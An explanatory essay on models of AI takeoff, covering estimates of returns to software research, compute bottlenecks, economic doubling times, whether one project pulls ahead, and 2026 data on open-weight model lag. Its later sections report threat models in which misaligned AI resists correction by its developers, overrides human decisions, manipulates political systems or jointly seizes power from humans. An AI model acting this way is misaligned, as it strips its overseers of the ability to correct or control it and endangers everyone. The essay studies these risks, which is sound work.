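Researchers can estimate r from past human research by comparing the growth of research effort with the improvement in software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of researchers publishing in the field as the measure of effort. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

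Eth and Davidson concluded that r was probably between 1 and 4, and reduced this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. They put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 per cent if hardware stayed fixed and people did not intervene to slow progress.

A few months later, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, arrived at a median of 1.2. They started from the image-recognition figure and made five adjustments:

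| Consideration | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains at new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

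Only the starting figure is a direct estimate of r. The adjustments involve a lot of judgement and are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Without the first adjustment, the final estimate would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden account for this uncertainty by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that the data used to estimate r can miss relevant research because ideas spread between fields. For example, the transformer architecture behind language models uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language-processing papers leaves out. If the missing research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true r would be higher than the estimate. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the formula still applies when research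 effort grows a thousandfold in a few years, since economists developed it for economies in which effort grows by a few per cent a year.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. In the historical data, computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress that seems to come from the added researchers may come from the added computing power. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while computing power stayed fixed, each researcher would have less for experiments.

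Ho and Whitfill estimate the size of this effect from how AI companies spend their research money. About two-thirds goes on computing power. In a standard economic model, this means that effective research grows only with the cube root of labour when computing power is fixed, so eight times as many researchers would do only twice as much. This divides r by three and puts all of their estimates of r below 1. If research cannot grow without more computing power as well as more labour, there is no explosion however high r is.

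Davidson replies, in his paper with Eth, that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an improvement lets researchers train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, they can run ten times as many experiments of that size. They can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Abundant AI labour could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early, and shift research towards methods that need little computing power.

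These workarounds are plausible, but some stop helping as AI advances. Davidson and Eth concede that researchers may learn little about much more capable models from experiments on small ones. If useful experiments get larger as fast as better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, researchers can't run any more of them than before.

Direct evidence is limited. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. Their basic model indicated that it can. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, indicated that research needs labour and computing power together.

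The disagreement has a large effect on the forecast. Davidson and Houlden reduced r from 4 to 3 to account for computing power no longer growing. If they had divided 4 by three instead, and made their other adjustments in proportion, their final value would be about 0.5. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the matter with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how many improvements they find.

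### The time needed to train each generation

A new AI system may take months to train, which could slow the loop even if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson think developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first training run takes two months and each later run is 10 per cent shorter than the last, even an unlimited number of runs would take 20 months in total. If each is 25 per cent shorter, the total is eight months.

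This works only if training time can keep falling towards zero, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that it almost certainly can't. If each pass through the loop improves AI by a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises while the passes get shorter, and growth becomes exponential once they reach their minimum length. Progress could still be nearly vertical by the post's definition if that minimum were a few days, but if it were several months, Chollet's view that the loop is held back by its surroundings would be closer to the truth.

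The same work casts doubt on how much we can learn from a present-day estimate of r. A value above 1 over some range is only limited evidence for an explosion, because what happens later depends on how r and the length of the loop change as AI improves.

### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden estimated how dramatic an explosion might be. They simulated what would happen after a company replaced each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. They assumed that this would initially speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, based on interviews, earlier forecasts and a simple economic model. They also assumed that AI software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. They ran the simulation many times with different values for each input.

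They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20 per cent. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. A year of progress here means total progress at the recent rate, about half of which came from added computing power. The simulation held computing power fixed, so software had to improve twice as fast to produce the same total progress.

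The 2021 model allows only a yes or no answer, but the most likely results fall between the two. Three years of progress in one year would be a major acceleration but hard to call nearly vertical. A user would have to decide how steep a rise counts as a yes.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* was more critical, pointing out that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees. The commenter worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

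The simulation also starts from full automation, whereas real automation is gradual. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by August 2026 AI was helping write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Davidson and Houlden note that earlier systems may find many of the easy improvements, leaving fewer for AI that can do the whole job.

Other forecasters differ mainly on how long the acceleration would last. In the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast that AI would go from outperforming human programmers to far surpassing the best human AI researchers in about eight months. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this advance amounts to about six years of progress at the recent rate, and their own model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast. Ege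 Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, that is about one year of AI progress, well short of the three years they consider likely.

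## How fast the economy would grow and who would hold advanced AI

The takeoff speed module in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses the answers about AI capability to forecast economic growth. If there is an intelligence explosion, the module assumes the economy grows roughly hyperbolically along with AI, with ever shorter doubling times, until it reaches physical limits. If there is no explosion, the economy enters a new mode of exponential growth, in which output doubles at regular intervals but much more often than now.

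Most of the module estimates that interval. Martin and Eth start from the two major past accelerations in economic growth, the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Based on those alone, they would expect the next doubling time to be "perhaps days to weeks".

### The estimate from farming and industry

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and found three modes of growth. In the fitted curve, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. When Hanson revised the paper in 2000, the actual doubling time was roughly 15 years. Hanson explained the difference by saying that the change from farming to industry was slow and still under way.

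If the next mode speeds up growth by as much as farming or industry did, the calculation runs:

224,000 / 909 ≈ 246, and 6.3 years / 246 ≈ 9 days (1.3 weeks)

909 / 6.3 ≈ 144, and 6.3 years / 144 ≈ 16 days (2.3 weeks)

Hanson added a comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans existed, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 weeks. The abstract of a later version of Hanson's paper gives a doubling time measured in days, and the blog post *Testing My Growth Model* gives a doubling every month or faster. "Days to weeks" fairly summarizes these figures. Starting from the actual doubling time of 15 years instead of 6.3 would give three to five weeks.

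The close agreement between the three results is misleading. Hanson also fitted a simpler curve, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. That curve splits industrialisation into two smaller accelerations, with doubling times of 58 and then 15 years, and implies that the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. Hanson preferred the first curve, but it did worse on a test using only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the following century, while the simpler curve predicted 35-fold and the true figure was 37-fold. The first curve predicted the new growth rate almost exactly, and its error came mainly from the timing of the transition.

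The early data are also poor. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who had built a statistical model of the same history doubted that we can learn more about it from sophisticated mathematics than from informal argument.

Martin and Eth then adjust the historical estimate. They raise the growth rate if improving AI is not difficult at the human level, does not become steeply harder beyond it, and meets no significant upper limit. Otherwise they lower it.

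The upward adjustment fits poorly with the rest of the model. Two of its conditions are also conditions for an intelligence explosion through software, and the only other condition for that explosion is that progress is limited mainly by intelligence. Since the adjustment applies only when there is no explosion, the model raises its growth estimate only when something other than intelligence is the main limit on progress. That limit is not an input to the estimate.

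### A range covering several orders of magnitude

Martin and Eth planned to express the result as a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the growth rate follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity whose estimate could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the median doubling time were two weeks and one standard deviation were a factor of ten, about two-thirds of the probability would lie between 1.4 days and 20 weeks, and about 8 per cent above one year. The distribution would cover both Hanson's view and that of the sceptic in Martin and Eth's table of positions, though the sceptic's would be in the tail.

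Martin and Eth use the "new" doubling time to mean the economy's doubling time once HLMI has matured but before physical limits, such as the speed of light, apply. This may be the fastest the economy ever doubles. The term needs a definition because growth may pass through many rates. Growth may still be accelerating during the first doubling that is faster than today's, and physical limits must eventually make it very slow.

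### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, as described in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so a slow takeoff would include several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme growth began. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes first, and there is no takeoff if output never doubles within a year.

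The test measures how abruptly growth speeds up, and the model's "new" doubling time measures how fast growth becomes. One can be high when the other is low. In Hanson's illustration of a transition to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the new growth mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 per cent of its previous value in 2040 and by 6 per cent in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040. If the extra growth kept multiplying by the same factor each year as it did between 2040 and 2041, output would rise by only about 30 per cent in the four years before its first one-year doubling. Hanson's scenario would therefore count as a fast takeoff although it involves no intelligence explosion, while Christiano expects an explosion and calls the takeoff slow.

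AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test to history, looking for any period in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found a clear case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution was gradual enough to pass. Hanson's curve shows the same pattern. It changes sharply with farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and smoothly with industry, which worked alongside farming. Hanson's illustration assumes a smoother transition, like the one to industry, but still fails the test because the new mode grows so much faster than the old one.

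### From capable AI to economic growth

Martin and Eth acknowledged that this part of the model needed much more detail. They thought regulation, slow politics and cost disease might greatly lengthen the new doubling time or cause periods of stagnation, even while AI kept improving.

Cost disease is the tendency of activities whose productivity does not improve to take up a growing share of spending. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the same purchases cost 55 per cent of what they did before. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, they still cost just over 50 per cent. HLMI can by definition do almost all information-processing work, so the half it can't make cheaper would have to be things like land, physical work and services that people want from other people.

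Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI becomes able to do things, from "impact takeoff", how quickly it changes the world. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. If the AI did what people intended, Davidson expected about ten years between its use in 20 per cent of economic tasks and its use in more than 95 per cent. Davidson expected use to spread more slowly than capabilities grew because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers and organisations facing replacement would resist, and people would be cautious about letting AI make every decision.

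Davidson held this view only weakly. AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and then release superhuman AI all at once, or such AI might persuade regulators to allow it everywhere. If the AI did not share its developers' aims, its impact could grow faster than its capability, because human decisions would limit its influence only until it could override them. Davidson estimated a chance of about 15 per cent that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added even $3 trillion a year to the economy.

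Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, takes this possibility as a reason not to define takeoff by world output. Kokotajlo thinks the most important point is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which could easily happen before growth accelerates. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but one copy might be enough to control a political faction. Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not speed up markedly until around 1850.

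Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Christiano's test in their 2021 debate. In the future he thought most likely, growth stays at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. The model instead represents his view as ever-faster economic growth. Martin and Eth partly allow for this by describing the output as the growth of the economy "or the next closest thing", but an explosion that ends the human economy has no doubling time in any ordinary sense.

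Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a measure closer to what gives a country or an AI power over others. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires automated factories and supply chains, so it takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk from AI expect automated science only to add modestly to progress or to stop it from slowing.

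This measure avoids the problem of cost disease, since a new weapon matters however small its share of spending. It also shows why a lead matters more in a fast takeoff, where being six months ahead in AI could mean being centuries ahead in weapons technology. But it has much the same weakness as output as a warning sign. In Cotra's own description of the fast view, physical technology barely improves during the software explosion, so an observer would see little until AI was already far beyond human ability.

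### Whether one project pulls ahead

The fourth output is whether HLMI is distributed by default, assuming no project like the Manhattan Project concentrates most of the world's research effort in one place. A separate module covers the possibility of such a project.

Martin and Eth took several of the factors from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in which Yudkowsky considered why the country with the most knowledge does not keep pulling further ahead of the rest. Knowledge crosses borders, so China, which could easily import what others had already discovered, was growing at about 8 per cent a year while Australia was growing at about 3 per cent. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, kept pulling away from chimpanzees because none of their genetic improvements spread to chimpanzees.

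A sudden jump in capability has the most direct effect in the model. One project will presumably make the jump before the others, so the model starts with a single leader. That assumption is reasonable if the jump comes from an idea that only one project has. If it comes from crossing a threshold in computing power, several companies with similar budgets might cross it within weeks of one another, so the leader would be alone only briefly.

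Even without a jump, high fixed costs could keep the number of projects small. Concentration is also more likely if extra hardware keeps improving HLMI a great deal, because a leader can spend its profits on more computers and extend its lead. It is less likely if AI systems are similar enough to trade code and learned skills, because one project's improvements can then soon benefit the rest. Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that AI designs were too varied for much of this trade, but conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements.

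The remaining factors depend partly on the speed of takeoff. HLMI is more likely to be distributed if copying a successful project is easier than making the original discovery, and less likely if developers keep their innovations secret. They have more reason to do so when using an innovation is worth more than selling it. Yudkowsky's example of selling being worth more is the novelist Stephen King, who gains far more from selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than from keeping it at home. Leaders might also absorb or eliminate their rivals. Martin and Eth thought this would be more likely in a race, or if HLMI resisted correction by its developers, since it might then take steps against rivals that people would have avoided.

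Fast takeoff affects these factors but does not by itself concentrate power. Suppose the leading project's AI doubles in capability every six months and a rival is three months behind, so the leader is about 40 per cent ahead. AI research then speeds up until capability doubles every week. If the rival speeds up only when it reaches the leader's old level three months later, the leader has doubled 13 more times by then and is about 8,000 times as capable. But if both get the new methods at once, the leader stays 40 per cent ahead, which is now a lead of only three or four days.

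Martin and Eth thought the uneven case more likely in a fast takeoff, because AI development would speed up more than the society around it, leaving rivals and governments less time to respond. Yudkowsky expected a single winner mainly because the returns to self-improvement seemed likely to be so large. If one discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would make the same discovery in that time.

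### How far followers trailed in 2026

The gap between the best proprietary models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, is useful evidence about imitation. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a public proprietary model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

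Other measurements vary. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models four months behind. These studies covered different models and used different tests, so the lower figures don't show that the gap shrank from eight months to three. In Raschka's own series, which uses one index throughout, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Those figures show no sign that the leaders were steadily pulling away.

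This is good evidence that imitation was easier than discovery, at least for abilities that benchmarks measure. It also weakens the argument from hardware. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, American laboratories relied on plentiful chips while Chinese companies worked more efficiently. Chinese models were 6 per cent behind in performance in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. If extra hardware gave a decisive and growing advantage, the gap should have widened.

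The evidence on secrecy is weaker, because these comparisons include only models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that used its best AI for research and delayed releasing it could have a much larger lead than the public record shows. A steady three-month lag also doesn't guarantee that HLMI would stay distributed, since a three-month gap grew to a factor of 8,000 in the example above.

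### From growth and distribution to catastrophe

The seventh post in the series, *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, connects these outputs to the ways HLMI could cause an existential catastrophe. Faster progress and sudden jumps leave people less time to notice and correct misbehaving AI, so both make misaligned HLMI more likely. Growth and distribution also affect whether one project or a coalition of projects gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition.

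One way for the leading project to gain such an advantage is through economic growth alone, taking no hostile action, until it produces more than half of world output. The model compares the time this would take with the project's lead over its rivals. Suppose a project begins with 0.1 per cent of world output and the rest of the economy stands still. It needs about ten doublings, which take ten years if it doubles every year and 20 weeks if it doubles every two weeks. To do this within a lead of 93 days, it would have to double about every nine days, which is at the fastest end of Hanson's estimates. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world has no comparable AI, since a project that grows only as fast as everyone else never increases its share.

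The post treats economic takeover as an upper limit on the advantage a project would need. Napoleon built the Grande Armée during his conquest of Europe, not before it, and Hitler took control of Germany largely by manipulating its political system. An AI skilled at manipulation might likewise need much less than half the world's output to take control.

If HLMI is distributed and nobody gains a decisive advantage, the model has three other paths to catastrophe. Many AI systems might pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want until civilisation can no longer change course. Misaligned systems might seek influence and together take power from humans. Finally, competition between people using AI that works exactly as intended might destroy most of what they value. Rapid growth makes the first two more likely because society comes to depend on AI sooner, and people can then no longer switch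 it off without a collapse.
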